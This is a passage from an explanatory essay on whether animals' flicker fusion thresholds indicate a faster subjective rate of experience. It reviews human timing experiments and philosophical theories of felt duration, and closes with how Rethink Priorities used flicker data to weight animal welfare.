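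To test the speed of vision, the researchers then had 12 people judge whether a light flickering at 3 to 12 Hz was slow or fast. The flicker seemed 0.14 Hz slower while they were preparing to reach. Finally, 11 people watched a stream of letters, one about every 47 ms, and said whether it had included a C or a G. They were right 7.2 percentage points more often than when they stayed still if the letter appeared in the last 300 ms before the signal to reach, but there was no reliable difference if it appeared at the start of the stream.

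The argument from flicker predicts this pattern. If vision takes in more per second, a disc should seem to last longer, a flickering light should seem to flicker more slowly, and a brief letter should be easier to identify.

However, the flicker seemed slower by only about 2% of the average rate shown, while the disc seemed to last about 7% longer. A single change in the speed of vision should have altered both by about the same proportion. Hagura and colleagues acknowledge the difference and point out that judging duration and judging rate are separate abilities. The flicker result was barely statistically significant, and all the flicker was slow enough for anyone to see.

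The letter results are the best evidence of faster vision, but people may have caught more letters simply because they were more alert just before they moved. The researchers reply that people who stayed still could give the letters their full attention and yet did worse. Their other evidence against alertness comes from the disc experiments, which measured only how long the disc seemed to last. A flicker fusion test just before people moved would check resolution more directly.

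*Perceptual lengthening of visual time throughout learning of hand-reaching actions* (Binetti, Mancinelli and colleagues, October 2026) supports the effect on duration. A brief visual signal seemed longer to people when they already knew where they were about to reach, and the effect grew as they practised and started their movements sooner. They were no better at telling similar durations apart, though, and the study did not test whether they could see faster changes.

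### Flicker that makes a light seem to last longer

Flicker changes how long a light seems to last. Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013), in *How Long Depends on How Fast*, used this effect to test whether changes that the brain follows but the person doesn't see can also make something seem to last longer. They fitted 30 people with goggles that shone flickering light into both eyes and measured three things in each.

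First, they recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) and found the fastest flicker that this activity still followed, which averaged 87 Hz. Next, they measured fusion thresholds, which averaged 49 Hz. Many people's brains therefore followed a range of flicker rates that looked steady to them. Finally, people compared a light of varying duration with a 2-second light that flickered at 166 Hz, too fast for any of them to see the flicker.

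Slow flicker made light seem to last much longer. The researchers estimated that two seconds of light at 4 Hz seemed as long as about 2.7 seconds of steady light. The effect shrank as the flicker got faster and was gone by about 55 Hz. Flicker that people could not see had no detectable effect, even when the EEG showed that their brain activity followed it. At any given rate, people who saw the flicker more often also tended to judge that the light lasted longer, while people with stronger EEG responses did not.

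The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers measured how much longer than 2 seconds a flickering light had to last before people reliably called it longer, and how much shorter before they reliably called it shorter. They then subtracted the first amount from the second. If flicker adds a fixed amount to the apparent duration, it lowers the first figure and raises the second by that amount, so the difference is twice what flicker adds. The evidence that unseen flicker has no effect is modest, since at some rates the data favoured that conclusion by only about two to one.

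The study is also evidence against a simple version of the idea that more changes per second make an interval feel longer. A light at 25 Hz flashes more than six times as often as one at 4 Hz, yet it seemed to last slightly less time. Felt duration depended instead on how clearly people saw the flicker.

Flicker too fast for people to see did not make a light seem to last longer. This is the most useful result for comparing species, because it suggests that a fast response in the nervous system does not lengthen apparent time unless the animal also perceives the changes. That is a reason to distrust thresholds from ERGs. The effect of visible flicker also faded as it approached the fusion threshold, so the fastest flicker a person can see adds almost nothing to how long a light seems to last. The results therefore give little support even to thresholds from trained animals as a measure of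 felt duration.

Other laboratories have confirmed that visible flicker lengthens apparent duration. In *The Amount of Time Dilation for Visual Flickers*, a 2018 study, people reproduced the duration of a flickering light as 1.16 seconds on average and a steady light as 0.95 seconds. In a preregistered study from October 2026, *Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation*, several kinds of flicker had effects of similar size. The 2018 study's explanation conflicts with that of Herbst and colleagues, because it links the effect to how strongly brain activity synchronizes with the flicker.

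These experiments changed the light, not anyone's temporal resolution. They show that what people see affects how long it seems to last, but they don't test whether someone with finer resolution experiences more time.

### Saying that time drags

In most of these experiments, people judged a duration, but the argument depends on how long an experience feels as it happens. Psychologists sometimes try to measure this feeling more directly by asking people how fast time seems to be passing.

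In *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016) gave smartphones to 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties or older. The phones sent each person 40 alerts over five days. After each alert, participants estimated the lengths of three sounds lasting 0.35 to 1.65 seconds and tried to hold down a button for 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. Then they rated how fast time was passing compared with the clock, from "much slower" to "much faster".

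People who said that time was dragging did not judge the sounds any differently. Mood predicted how fast time seemed to pass better than the sound judgments did. Time seemed to pass faster when people were happy or absorbed in something and slower when they were sad. One weakness is that the questions covered different lengths of time, and a dull afternoon can drag even if a one-second sound seems no longer than usual.

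Martinelli and Droit-Volet (2022), in *Judgment of duration and passage of time in prospective and retrospective conditions*, avoided this problem by asking both questions about the same event. Each of 803 students looked once at a black-and-white pattern, then estimated how long it had been on the screen and rated how quickly the time had passed. The two answers were related for patterns shown for 80 to 180 seconds, but not for those shown for 20 to 45 seconds. Boredom was the best predictor of how slowly time seemed to pass, however long the pattern was shown.

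People who say that time flew may not be describing a feeling. Mogensen cites a warning from Wearden and colleagues that people sometimes say this only because they looked at a clock and found it was later than they thought.

This affects how much the experiments on resolution can prove. In the tower experiment, people timed their memory of the fall, and in the reaching experiment they judged whether discs appeared for a long or short time before they reached. Either judgement could change independently of felt duration. The slower-looking flicker in the reaching experiment is more relevant to the argument because it concerns how an event looks as it unfolds, but it is also one of the smallest effects.

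### Flicker thresholds and time judgements in the same people

A more obvious test is to measure CFF and the sense of time in the same people and see whether they correlate. Two studies from 2026 measured both, though comparing them was not the main aim of either.

In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested 55 people, mostly students. They measured each person's CFF and the speed of their alpha rhythm, the brain wave that Haarlem had also studied. Participants also estimated how long a dot stayed on a screen (0.3 to 1.1 seconds) and judged which of two dots had lasted longer.

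The speed of people's alpha rhythm had no significant correlation with their average estimate of how long a dot lasted (0.08). If each alpha cycle were one moment of experience, people with faster rhythms would have more moments in a second, and the dot might seem to them to last longer. Their estimates were more consistent, though (a correlation of −0.30 between rhythm speed and how much their answers varied), much as a ruler with finer marks gives more precise measurements.

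CFF was not significantly related to the alpha rhythm (−0.09), consistent with the result in Haarlem's thesis. The researchers focused on the rhythm rather than on whether people with higher flicker thresholds gave longer estimates, but they have posted their behavioural data for others to analyse.

The other study, *Disturbances in time perception in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Mavrogiorgou, Amanpour and colleagues, 2026), compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people. The patients reported far more trouble with time on a questionnaire, including on the questions about how time passes. But the groups did not differ reliably in their average flicker thresholds (43.6 Hz for patients, 44.2 Hz for healthy people) or in their estimates of how long a light stayed on (1 to 32 seconds). The study also found no link between questionnaire scores and flicker thresholds within either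 group.

The groups were small, all the patients were taking antidepressants, and nobody had validated the questionnaire beforehand. It also mixed questions about how time feels with questions about practical matters, such as how well people manage their time. The results suggest that a person's experience of time can be disturbed while their flicker threshold stays normal, but they are weak evidence about whether a second feels longer to the patients.

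An earlier study by the same group fits the argument somewhat better. Mavrogiorgou and colleagues report that patients with schizophrenia had unusual results in both flicker fusion and duration estimation, while depressed patients were more like healthy people on both. But an illness that affects much of the brain could disturb the two abilities independently.

### Dimming the lights

Everyone's visual temporal resolution falls in the evening as the light dims. In the experiment by Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues, making the light ten times dimmer lowered the average flicker threshold by about a third. If experienced time were proportional to the threshold at each moment, a song on the radio would seem to play about one and a half times as fast to someone who had dimmed the lamps that much.

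Music doesn't seem to speed up when a person's visual resolution falls. This is an everyday observation, not a controlled experiment, so it can't rule out a slight change, but people would surely notice if music seemed to speed up by half. A person's resolution can therefore fall a long way without a matching fall in their rate of experience.

In reply, Schukraft's Rethink Priorities report proposes using only a species' highest threshold. The brain processes that set the pace of experience might limit how high the threshold can go, even if it varies with the light below that limit. If so, the highest threshold is evidence about that pace.

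The reply is coherent, but it weakens the argument by giving up the most intuitive reason for believing in the link, that seeing more changes per second makes a second feel longer. The argument then relies on the possibility that a third factor, such as the general speed of the brain, raises both the maximum threshold and the rate of experience. But a species' highest threshold can depend on its eyes as well as its brain, so a higher threshold need not mean a faster brain.

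### From changes in one person to differences between species

Felt duration and visual resolution could be related across species even if they can change separately in one person. Small animals have faster hearts than large ones, even though your heart speeds up when you run without your body getting any smaller. Similarly, a fright could change only a person's felt duration, and a dim room only their resolution, yet species with fast vision could also have fast experience if evolution had sped up their whole nervous systems.

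The human experiments do show that a change in visual resolution doesn't always produce a change in felt duration, or vice versa. Anyone who infers a bird's rate of experience from its high flicker fusion threshold therefore has to explain why the two should go together in birds. The evolutionary argument is an attempt to explain this, and the human experiments neither support nor refute it.

Comparing people with high and low thresholds looks like a better model for comparing species, since Haarlem and colleagues found that these differences are fairly stable. But duration estimates may be unable to reveal a stable difference in the rate of experience. Suppose one person has always experienced twice as much time per second as another. Both learned from clocks what a second is, so both would say that a one-second tone lasts one second. The 55 people in the alpha study also practised beforehand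 with feedback on the true durations, which would have removed any remaining difference. The same applies to an animal that learns to wait ten seconds for food, because it learns how long ten seconds feels to an animal of its kind.

People can report a change in their rate of experience only if it happens quickly enough for them to compare the new rate with the old one. A better experiment would keep the light constant, change the person's state, and measure the fusion threshold and felt duration together. None of the experiments on falling, surprise or reaching did this. Drugs that shift the flicker threshold might make it possible, if researchers could separate the drugs' effect on vision from their effects on mood and attention.

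If felt duration reliably rose and fell with the threshold under those conditions, we would have some reason to expect the same link in animals with similar brains. But the changes before a reach are a few per cent, while the fastest flycatcher's threshold is 2.4 times the usual human one, and nobody knows whether a link that holds for small changes within one brain would hold for such a large difference between two.

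## What it could mean to experience more time per second

Suppose a flycatcher's conscious mind does run faster than a person's. According to premise 4, the bird then experiences more time per second, but the premise leaves open what the bird has more of.

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, describes the kind of difference that needs explaining. One healthy mind might hear a one-second tone the way another hears a two-second tone, and differ from it in the same way for every other duration and speed that both can perceive. Neither mind is wrong about how long the tone lasts, but the first seems to experience twice as much time during it. In the argument from flicker, the flycatcher is the first mind and a person is the second.

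Philosophers have suggested several things that a mind that experiences more time per second might have more of, including frames of experience, thoughts, chances to act and information. Whether a high flicker threshold is evidence of more experienced time depends on which suggestion is right.

### Counting frames

Merino-Rajme (2014), in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, holds that conscious experience comes in separate units, or quanta, which are a kind of perceptual frame. Each quantum presents a short stretch of the world as a unified whole, and that stretch feels one unit long. A longer event feels as long as the number of quanta it fills. An event too short to fill a quantum feels as long as the share of the quantum it seems to take up. For longer events, this gives a simple formula:

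felt duration = frames per second × clock time

A mind's rate of experience is then the number of frames it has per second. If your frames last half a second, a ten-second tune fills 20 of them. If another mind's frames last a quarter of a second, the same tune fills 40 and feels twice as long to that mind.

The theory is very attractive because it provides a unit, the frame, which we could in principle count in a bird as well as in a person. Von Baer's moments of life were an early version of the same idea.

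Merino-Rajme suggests that people keep a rough count of their frames, but experience does not seem to come in frames. William James wrote that consciousness does not appear to itself chopped up into bits. Mogensen proposes that the number of frames could determine felt duration even if nobody is aware of them. A person whose frames sped up might notice only that they could suddenly see finer detail, such as the small course corrections of a hunting fly, and might therefore feel that time had slowed.

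Frames may not explain every change in how time feels. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (2022), Merino-Rajme suggests that time can seem to pass only in an isolated branch of a person's experience, so less time seems to have passed in the main timeline.

### How long a frame lasts

The theory works only if experience comes in frames. An illusion called colour phi is some evidence that it does. Two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, and people see one disc move across and change colour halfway. The brain has no information about the second colour until the second disc appears, so it must put the scene together afterwards. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, take this as evidence against a continuous stream of perception. But people might instead have one experience and then, a moment later, a revised experience of what just happened.

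Herzog and colleagues also describe an experiment on how long the brain processes a percept. People saw two vertical bars slightly out of line, then immediately a pair with the opposite offset. Together the pairs lasted 60 ms, and people saw them as a single pair. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head could change which offset dominated, even 400 ms after the bars had appeared. The researchers conclude that the percept could not have become conscious before then.

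This shows a long delay, which is not the same as a long frame. A car factory may take a day to build each car and still finish one every minute, because it works on many at once.

A 2020 experiment by Herzog's group, which Mogensen describes, is better evidence about the length of the frames. People watched a stream of vertical lines, some of them with offsets. Two opposite offsets cancelled out if they came within 450 ms. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two combined, although the third came 160 ms after the second. If the brain pooled signals over a sliding window, the second and third should have combined as well. The result makes sense if one window closed at about 450 ms and the third offset fell into the next.

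Researchers still dispute the interpretation. Fekete and colleagues criticised the model, and Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog replied in *Building perception block by block* (2019) that simple sliding windows cannot explain illusions of movement such as colour phi. Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, which would make each frame about a tenth of a second long.

| Proposed length of a frame | Frames per second | Cycles of 60 Hz flicker per frame |
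|---|---|---|
| 450 ms (Herzog's windows) | 2.2 | 27 |
| 100 ms (an alpha rhythm of 10 Hz) | 10 | 6 |
| 17 ms (one flicker cycle) | 60 | 1 |

### From flicker to frames

If Herzog and colleagues are right, the human CFF cannot be the number of frames per second, because a 60 Hz light would go through 27 cycles in a single window.

Herzog and colleagues' model offers a possible explanation for how people can see such fast flicker with such slow frames. In the model, the brain first analyses the scene unconsciously, with fine timing, and labels what it finds. An object might be labelled "green", "slanted" and "50 ms long". When the analysis is complete, all the labels become conscious together. Flicker could be another label, which people experience as a quality of the light without experiencing each flash.

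The researchers call the duration of a conscious percept and the temporal resolution of vision "independent issues". They compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. A watch with a faster crystal would not have to change its display more often.

To use CFF as evidence, the frame theory therefore needs a further claim about how the two are related across species. The simplest is that every species fits the same number of flicker cycles into a frame:

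frames per second = CFF ÷ 27

The pied flycatcher with a threshold of 146 Hz would then have 5.4 frames per second, each lasting about 185 ms. A three-minute song would fill about 970 of the bird's frames and 400 of a person's. But if the bird's frames lasted 450 ms, like a person's, the song would fill 400 frames for both, and the bird would merely see more detail in each.

Many theories of discrete perception give some reason to expect finer resolution from shorter frames, because two events are less likely to fall into the same frame. But this reasoning applies only when the frame's length limits what people can tell apart, and in Herzog's model the length doesn't set that limit.

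Faster eyes would also save little time if later processing takes up most of the frame. Suppose the eye's response takes up 50 of the 450 ms. Making that response 2.4 times as fast would save about 29 ms and increase the number of frames per second by only 7%. For the number of frames to increase by a factor of 2.4, everything else in the window would have to speed up too.

Herzog and colleagues think the windows are long because making sense of a scene is hard. In a football match, 22 players move and cross in front of one another, and the brain has to work out which of many possible scenes would produce the image on the retina. It settles on an answer sooner for simple scenes, so the windows come at irregular intervals and vary in length. Window length also varies in the model from *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment*, where it depends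 on how long a run of noticeable stimuli lasts.

Frames of uneven length are a problem for the theory even if we set birds aside. If every frame feels one unit long, a confusing scene that takes the brain longer to work out should feel shorter than an equally long simple one, because it fills fewer frames. A species would also have only an average frame rate, which would depend on what its members usually look at.

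The alpha rhythm would give a steadier count, and there is some evidence that it affects time judgements. Mogensen cites an experiment by Mioni and colleagues, who used weak alternating currents to speed up or slow down people's alpha rhythms. Speeding up the rhythm made people judge a stimulus to be longer, and slowing it down had the opposite effect. The frame theory predicts this, though the experiment measured judged rather than felt duration. But neither Haarlem's thesis nor the 2026 study by Morrow and colleagues found a link between people's alpha rhythms and their flicker thresholds. If alpha cycles are frames, CFF does not seem to indicate how many a person has per second.

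Researchers could look for frames in birds more directly by adapting the experiment with the offset lines. They would train birds to report which way a line was offset, then find the longest gap at which two opposite offsets still cancelled. A gap much shorter than 450 ms would be better evidence of a high frame rate than any flicker threshold.

### Thought measured against the world

A rock climber falls for one second and says afterwards that it seemed like ten. *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips, 2013) uses a case like this to raise a puzzle. We naturally think that hearing a long note takes as long as the note seems to last. If experiencing the fall also took as long as the fall seemed to last, the climber would still be experiencing it nine seconds after hitting the ground.

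Phillips answers that people perceive durations only by comparison. They can compare one sound with another, or an event with the thinking, remembering and imagining they do while it happens. The climber's experience of the fall lasted one second, but that second contained as much mental activity as ten ordinary ones. On this account, an event feels longer the more conscious thought takes place during it.

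Arstila (2012) gives a similar explanation in *Time slows down during accidents* and collects reports that support it. In a 1977 survey of 101 people who had been in sudden danger, 72% said that time had slowed and 61% said that their thoughts had sped up. A jet pilot whose plane failed at launch remembered going through more than a dozen recovery steps in about three seconds.

Phillips points out that people often report both that the world slowed down and that their thoughts sped up. If the world simply looked slow, there would be no reason for their thoughts to seem fast as well. Both reports make sense if people are comparing the speed of their thoughts with the speed of events. They can then describe the same difference as a slower world or a faster mind, depending on whether they take their thinking or the world as the standard.

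The account also better explains why such a reaction would be useful. Thinking faster might help someone escape a tiger, but seeing the tiger in slow motion would not, because it would arrive just as soon. Phillips adds that fever, stimulants such as caffeine, and trains of rapid clicks all make intervals seem longer, and that there are signs they also speed up thinking. In one study, people did arithmetic faster when they heard clicks.

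On both philosophers' accounts, the world can seem slow because thought has sped up, whether or not vision has. Survivors sometimes report unusually clear sight or hearing, but neither account requires sharper senses. The failure to find a large gain in resolution during free fall therefore doesn't count against either account. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) lists four possible explanations of slowed time: the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, it processes the samples faster, or memory stores more. Arstila and Phillips reject the first and last. A flicker threshold would be most useful as evidence if the first were right.

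If this account is true, we can learn little about experienced time from a high CFF. An insect might see extremely fast but have hardly any thoughts, and events would then seem short to it, however finely its eyes divided them. A threshold would be indirect evidence at best, and only in species where fast vision goes with fast thinking. It would make more sense to study the thinking.

Arstila also suggests that people's sense of the normal speed of events adapts to their usual conditions, which is why time seems slow only in unusual situations. If so, a flycatcher whose thoughts were always faster than events around it would not have the feeling of slowed time that survivors describe.

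### What counts as one thought

Phillips explains slowed time by an unusually large amount of mental activity but does not say how to measure that amount. To compare a flycatcher with a person on this account, we would need a unit for measuring how much mental activity each has per second.

Our inability to count thoughts may not matter much when we compare one person's experiences, since a driver in a skid can be thinking much faster than usual even if nobody can say how many thoughts the driver has. It is a bigger problem when we compare species. A person adding two numbers and a flycatcher choosing between two insects might both take half a second, but it is unclear whether each has one thought in that time or the person has a hundred and the bird three. Mogensen compares the question to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

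Charge and water each have good units, so we can compare the flow in two wires or in two pipes, but those units don't let us compare a wire with a pipe. Similarly, there could be a sensible measure of thought for people and another for flycatchers, with no way to convert between them.

Phillips concedes that the speed of thought is hard to measure even in people. Scores on mental tests are a natural choice, but someone with extreme anxiety or mania may think very fast and still do badly on them.

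### Chances to act

In *Experiencing Time* (2016), the philosopher Simon Prosser connects the apparent speed of events to what a creature can do about them. Lee (2017) discusses this proposal in *Explaining away temporal flow*. An event might look quick, for instance, because it is hard to make out and respond to. A hand coming down on a table would then look quick to an animal that cannot get out of the way and slow to a fly that easily can.

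On this view, a person whose brain processes all ran faster would see the world in slow motion. Prosser calls the unit of subjective time an "A-second", and the faster person would live through more A-seconds in each ordinary second.

Flicker thresholds have a modest role here, because managing an event depends partly on being able to make it out. It also depends on reacting in time, which is limited by latency and muscle speed. According to Mogensen, a killer fly needs only 6 to 9 ms to process an image and prepare an action, while human light-sensitive cells take 30 to 60 ms just to begin signalling to the brain. If Prosser is right, such latencies matter at least as much as CFF.

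Lee objects that chances to act cannot be added up to measure time. Suppose a short warning lets a bird turn its head and a longer one lets it take off. This ranks the two intervals, but does not make the second feel any particular number of times as long as the first. Without such ratios, we could perhaps say that the fly experiences more time per second than a person, but not how much more.

### The amount of information

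Slow-motion film shows details that people otherwise miss, such as the separate wingbeats of a hummingbird. This makes it tempting to say that a second feels longer when more information passes through the mind. Lee points out that "information" could mean at least four things here:

- how improbable the perceived scene was, which is the basis of Shannon's measure in bits
- how large the brain's representation of the scene is, for example in the number of yes-or-no questions it answers
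- how finely the senses separate things in space or time
- how many of the perceived events serve as cues to the passage of time

A flicker threshold measures only the third, and only for vision. The others could rank animals differently. In recordings by Niven and colleagues, a fleshfly's light-sensitive cell carried more than five times as many bits per second as a fruit fly's. But an eye with more cells can also carry more bits, even if no cell works faster. A large animal with slow eyes could therefore rank above a small one with fast eyes, although the idea was to explain what is special about fast eyes.

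The second measure has the same problem as counting thoughts, because the size of a representation depends on how it is encoded. The same description of a room takes a different number of letters in English and in Finnish, and the brains of two species may encode a scene far more differently than two languages describe it.

Lee's main objection applies to all four measures. The brain could use the flow of information as a clue to how much time has passed, as we use the sand in an hourglass, or felt duration could simply be the amount of information. The argument from flicker needs something like the second possibility, but Lee finds only the first plausible.

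A creature might take in plenty of information but have no mechanism for tracking time, in which case the flow of information would not give it any experience of duration. Another might track time with an internal clock unaffected by that flow. Lee likewise argues, against Phillips, that a burst of thoughts affects how long something seems only if some timing mechanism in the brain keeps track of them.

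Everyday experience is also evidence against the view that felt duration is the amount of information a person takes in. Hearing has much finer temporal resolution than vision, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly in what people hear than in what they see. Closing your eyes cuts off most of that information but does not make time seem to speed up. If anything, an hour in front of a blank wall feels longer than an hour in a busy street.

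These examples make it hard to believe that felt duration is simply the temporal resolution of vision. CFF would be a good measure of felt duration if it were. If the brain only uses information as a clue to duration, a high threshold might mean that the flycatcher's internal clock has more ticks to count. But a second would not necessarily feel longer to the bird, just as a stopwatch that counts hundredths of a second does not record a longer time for the same race than one that counts tenths.

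### Whether a stretch of experience has a length

Lee also doubts that a stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. On one view, hearing a short tune is a process with parts, so the experience of the first note comes before the experience of the second. Each part could then have a felt length, and the felt length of the whole could increase or decrease relative to clock time.

Lee prefers the atomic view, on which a single experience presents several notes at once, as having come one after another. The experience need not last as long as the sequence it presents, just as a photograph of a long street need not be long. Lee's reason is that the brain has to combine signals that arrive at different times before it can represent their order or duration. The "50 ms" label in Herzog's model similarly represents a duration without having to last that long itself.

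If the atomic view is right, a minute of experience is just a series of atomic experiences, with no felt length beyond what each one presents. One could still try to count them, as in the frame theory, but Lee thinks they may overlap in a messy continuum, which would leave no definite number to count.

If all of experience had a single felt length, everything in it would also have to stretch together. But when an unexpected photograph seemed to last longer in Pariyadath and Eagleman's experiments, the beep that came with it did not sound lower. Stetson and colleagues likewise concluded from the free-fall experiment that subjective time has separable components. One could reply that vision and hearing each have their own felt length, but Lee then asks how many independently stretching streams a mind contains.

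The atomic view has an odd consequence. Suppose a fast mind and a slow one are both in constant, equally intense pain for five minutes. Their pain is the same at every moment, so on Lee's view the pains themselves feel the same, even if the fast mind has more thoughts in the meantime. By the same reasoning, five minutes of constant pain in one person feels the same as fifteen, because each moment of the shorter pain matches a moment of the longer one and Lee does not count clock time as part of how a pain feels.

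Lee accepts this, and says that the nearest thing to a felt duration is how long an experience seems in retrospect. But a person's impression may change depending on when they look back, and someone too dazed may have no impression at all. Mogensen describes a mind that forgets everything after a second. It could not tell two minutes of pain from one, yet it surely goes through more pain in two. Mogensen therefore suggests building up felt duration from its parts, without requiring anyone to experience the whole interval. This avoids relying on memory, but again raises the question of how to measure the parts.

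### Comparing two minds

These difficulties suggest a more radical view, that there is no fact about how fast one mind experiences time relative to another. On this view, there is no fact about whether a flycatcher has 2.4 times as much experienced time per second as a person, 1.1 times as much, or the same amount. Lee does not go quite this far, since he allows that the same tone could seem longer to one creature than to another.

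One argument for this view is that a mind can't tell from its own experience how fast it is running. Phillips discusses a planet, invented by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, where everything happens twice as fast as on Earth, including what goes on in people's heads. Phillips holds that a man there would be aware of durations exactly as his counterpart on Earth is, because thoughts and events keep the same pace relative to each other. Lee imagines one person watching a two-hour film and another watching it sped up to one hour. If the second person's mind ran twice as fast, their experiences could match from moment to moment.

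The other argument is that the possible measures need not agree. A bird might have more than twice a person's visual resolution, the same number of frames, fewer thoughts and quicker reactions. The theories give no way to combine these into one rate, and some may have no common unit.

Mogensen argues that we can't settle whether time passes more slowly for a hummingbird by imagining whether it would seem slow to a person who suddenly took the bird's point of view. It is unclear what taking that point of view would involve, and what a person imagines is hardly evidence about the bird.

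Mogensen offers a better reply, which is to compare species by the normal value of whatever changes in people when time seems to slow down. Suppose time seemed slow to people when their frames shortened from 450 to 300 ms. A bird whose frames always lasted 300 ms would then have one and a half times as many frames per second as a person normally does.

This answers the first argument, because a rate can differ between two minds without either feeling the difference. In the film example, the two people have matching experiences, but one has them in half the clock time. Whether we count frames, thoughts or perceived events, that person has twice as many per second. The radical view is therefore hard to maintain for two minds that go through the same steps at different speeds.

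The second argument is harder to answer for minds as different as a bird's and a person's. Mogensen accepts that several changes might each make time seem slow, so there could be more than one kind of felt duration, each with its own rate. If the flycatcher's rate were faster than a person's for every kind, we could reasonably say that it experiences more time per second, even without an exact ratio. If it were faster for some kinds and slower for others, the question of which mind is faster might have no answer until we specified the kind of felt duration.

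## How researchers have used flicker thresholds to compare animal welfare

A charity with a fixed budget may have to choose between getting hens out of cages and improving conditions for farmed fish before philosophers agree on what felt duration is. In *Weighing animal welfare*, Fischer (2024) tries to answer questions of this kind, such as when money does more good for pigs than for chickens and which fish are worst off in commercial farming. The book's editor, Bob Fischer, is a philosopher who led a project on comparing species at Rethink Priorities.

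The Welfare Footprint Project's *Animal Welfare Science Must Look at Time* (2023) recommends measuring how long animals spend in pain, because time is a universal unit that lets researchers compare very different harms, as they already do in human health. But if a hen experiences more time per hour than a carp does, an hour of equally intense pain might be worse for the hen.

The charity would need more than a ranking of species to make its choice. Fischer's *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025) pointed out that the usual welfare assessments rank conditions without showing how much worse one is than another, which policy analysts need to know. Flicker thresholds are attractive because they are numerical and researchers have already measured them in many species.

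### Thirteen possible measures

Schukraft's report on flicker followed another 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, on whether the rate of experience differs between species and how researchers could measure it.

If suffering is intensity multiplied by felt duration, as Schukraft holds, a fast rate of experience increases the effect of every pain and pleasure an animal has. But a capacity for very intense joy makes no difference to an animal that never feels much joy.

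The earlier report considered thirteen possible measures of the rate of experience. Some concern how quickly signals travel through the nervous system, which depends on how closely neurons are packed and how thick and well insulated the nerve fibres are. Others are behavioural, including reaction times and the "attentional blink". In this effect, people who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second target about 300 ms later, although they usually catch it after 100 or 700 ms. A shorter blink in another species might indicate faster conscious processing. The remaining measures include the temporal resolution of sight, hearing and smell.

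Based on these measures, Schukraft thought that rates of experience probably differ among animals by no more than a factor of 100. People fall roughly in the middle of that range, so an animal is unlikely to experience time more than ten times faster or slower than we do. Schukraft suggested that songbirds and honeybees experience time at 2 to 10 times the human rate.

Flicker thresholds alone would put songbirds and honeybees near the bottom of that range. The highest pied flycatcher threshold is 2.4 times the usual human one, and a honeybee threshold of 200 Hz is 3.3 times the human one. The case for higher figures depends on other evidence. Songbirds' hearing resolves time three to five times more finely than ours, and their neurons are densely packed. Honeybees can separate two odours that arrive 6 ms apart, and they have almost a million neurons in less than a cubic millimetre.

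The measures don't always agree, however. A white-beaked dolphin's hearing has about ten times the temporal resolution of a person's, which suggests a fast rate of experience, but dolphins' neurons are among the most widely spaced of any vertebrate's, which suggests a slow one. Some very fast responses, such as the 5 ms startle of certain flies, are probably reflexes.

How an animal compares with a human can depend greatly on the measure used. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, puts a chicken's neuron count at about 0.24% of a person's and its flicker threshold at 145% of the usual human figure. About a third of the species in Schukraft's flicker report have higher thresholds than people. Schukraft saw this unfamiliar ranking as a reminder that prejudice may shape our intuitions about which animals matter most, but did not conclude that these animals matter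 more than we do.

### Where the 39% comes from

Schukraft's estimate of about 40% that flicker thresholds track experienced time combines several personal judgements, which the flicker report for Rethink Priorities sets out:

- There is a 45% chance that people's rate of experience ever really changes, for example in an accident.
- If it does, there is a 90% chance that species differ in their usual rates.
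- If it doesn't, there is still a 55% chance that species differ.
- If species differ, there is a 55% chance that CFF tracks the difference under ideal conditions.

The chance that species differ is therefore:

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71

Multiplying by the chance that CFF tracks the difference gives:

0.71 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39

Schukraft used "differ" to mean that some animals experience time at least twice as fast as others for at least half of their waking lives.

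The experiments on people have a limited effect on this result. It would range from about 0.30, for someone certain that slowed time is only an illusion of memory, to about 0.50, for someone certain that it is real. The last judgement in the list has more influence, because the final figure is proportional to it. That judgement is also hard to test, since nobody has an independent measure of an animal's rate of experience to compare with its flicker threshold. Schukraft's 90% confidence interval for the final figure, 0.33 to 0.45, seems narrow for such uncertain judgements.

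Schukraft defined "ideal conditions" as comparisons between mammals or birds that are active by day and rely mainly on vision. This excludes most of the animals a charity might want to compare. Chickens and people qualify, but bats, rats, fish, insects and crustaceans do not. Schukraft did suggest a fast rate for honeybees, but on other grounds. Schukraft gave a 1% chance that, if species do differ in how fast they experience time, CFF tracks the difference under all conditions.

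Schukraft also warned against using thresholds directly in estimates of how much good a charity does per dollar, since experienced time may not be proportional to CFF. Thresholds become harder to compare as animals differ more in body, habitat and ancestry, but the results can be implausible even for similar animals. Schukraft's list puts salmon at about 72 Hz and trout at about 27 Hz, so weighting by CFF would make an hour of pain count 2.7 times as much for a salmon as for a trout.

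### A worked multiplier

A chicken's threshold is 87 Hz and the usual human figure is 60 Hz, so if experienced time were proportional to CFF, an hour of pain would count 1.45 times as much for the chicken as an hour of equally intense pain for a person. This calculation is only an illustration, and Schukraft did not endorse it as an estimate.

Suppose we give this a 39% chance of being right and otherwise count the two hours equally. The average is:

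0.39 × 1.45 + 0.61 × 1 ≈ 1.18

The same calculation for some other animals gives:

| Animal | Threshold | Ratio to 60 Hz | Average at 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pied flycatcher (highest result) | 146 Hz | 2.43 | 1.56 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 Hz | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Chicken | 87 Hz | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| American red squirrel | 60 Hz | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten hours of pain for a chicken would then count as much as 11.8 hours for a person. This is a modest correction for a charity comparing hens with people, and uncertainty about how intensely a hen can suffer could easily matter more.

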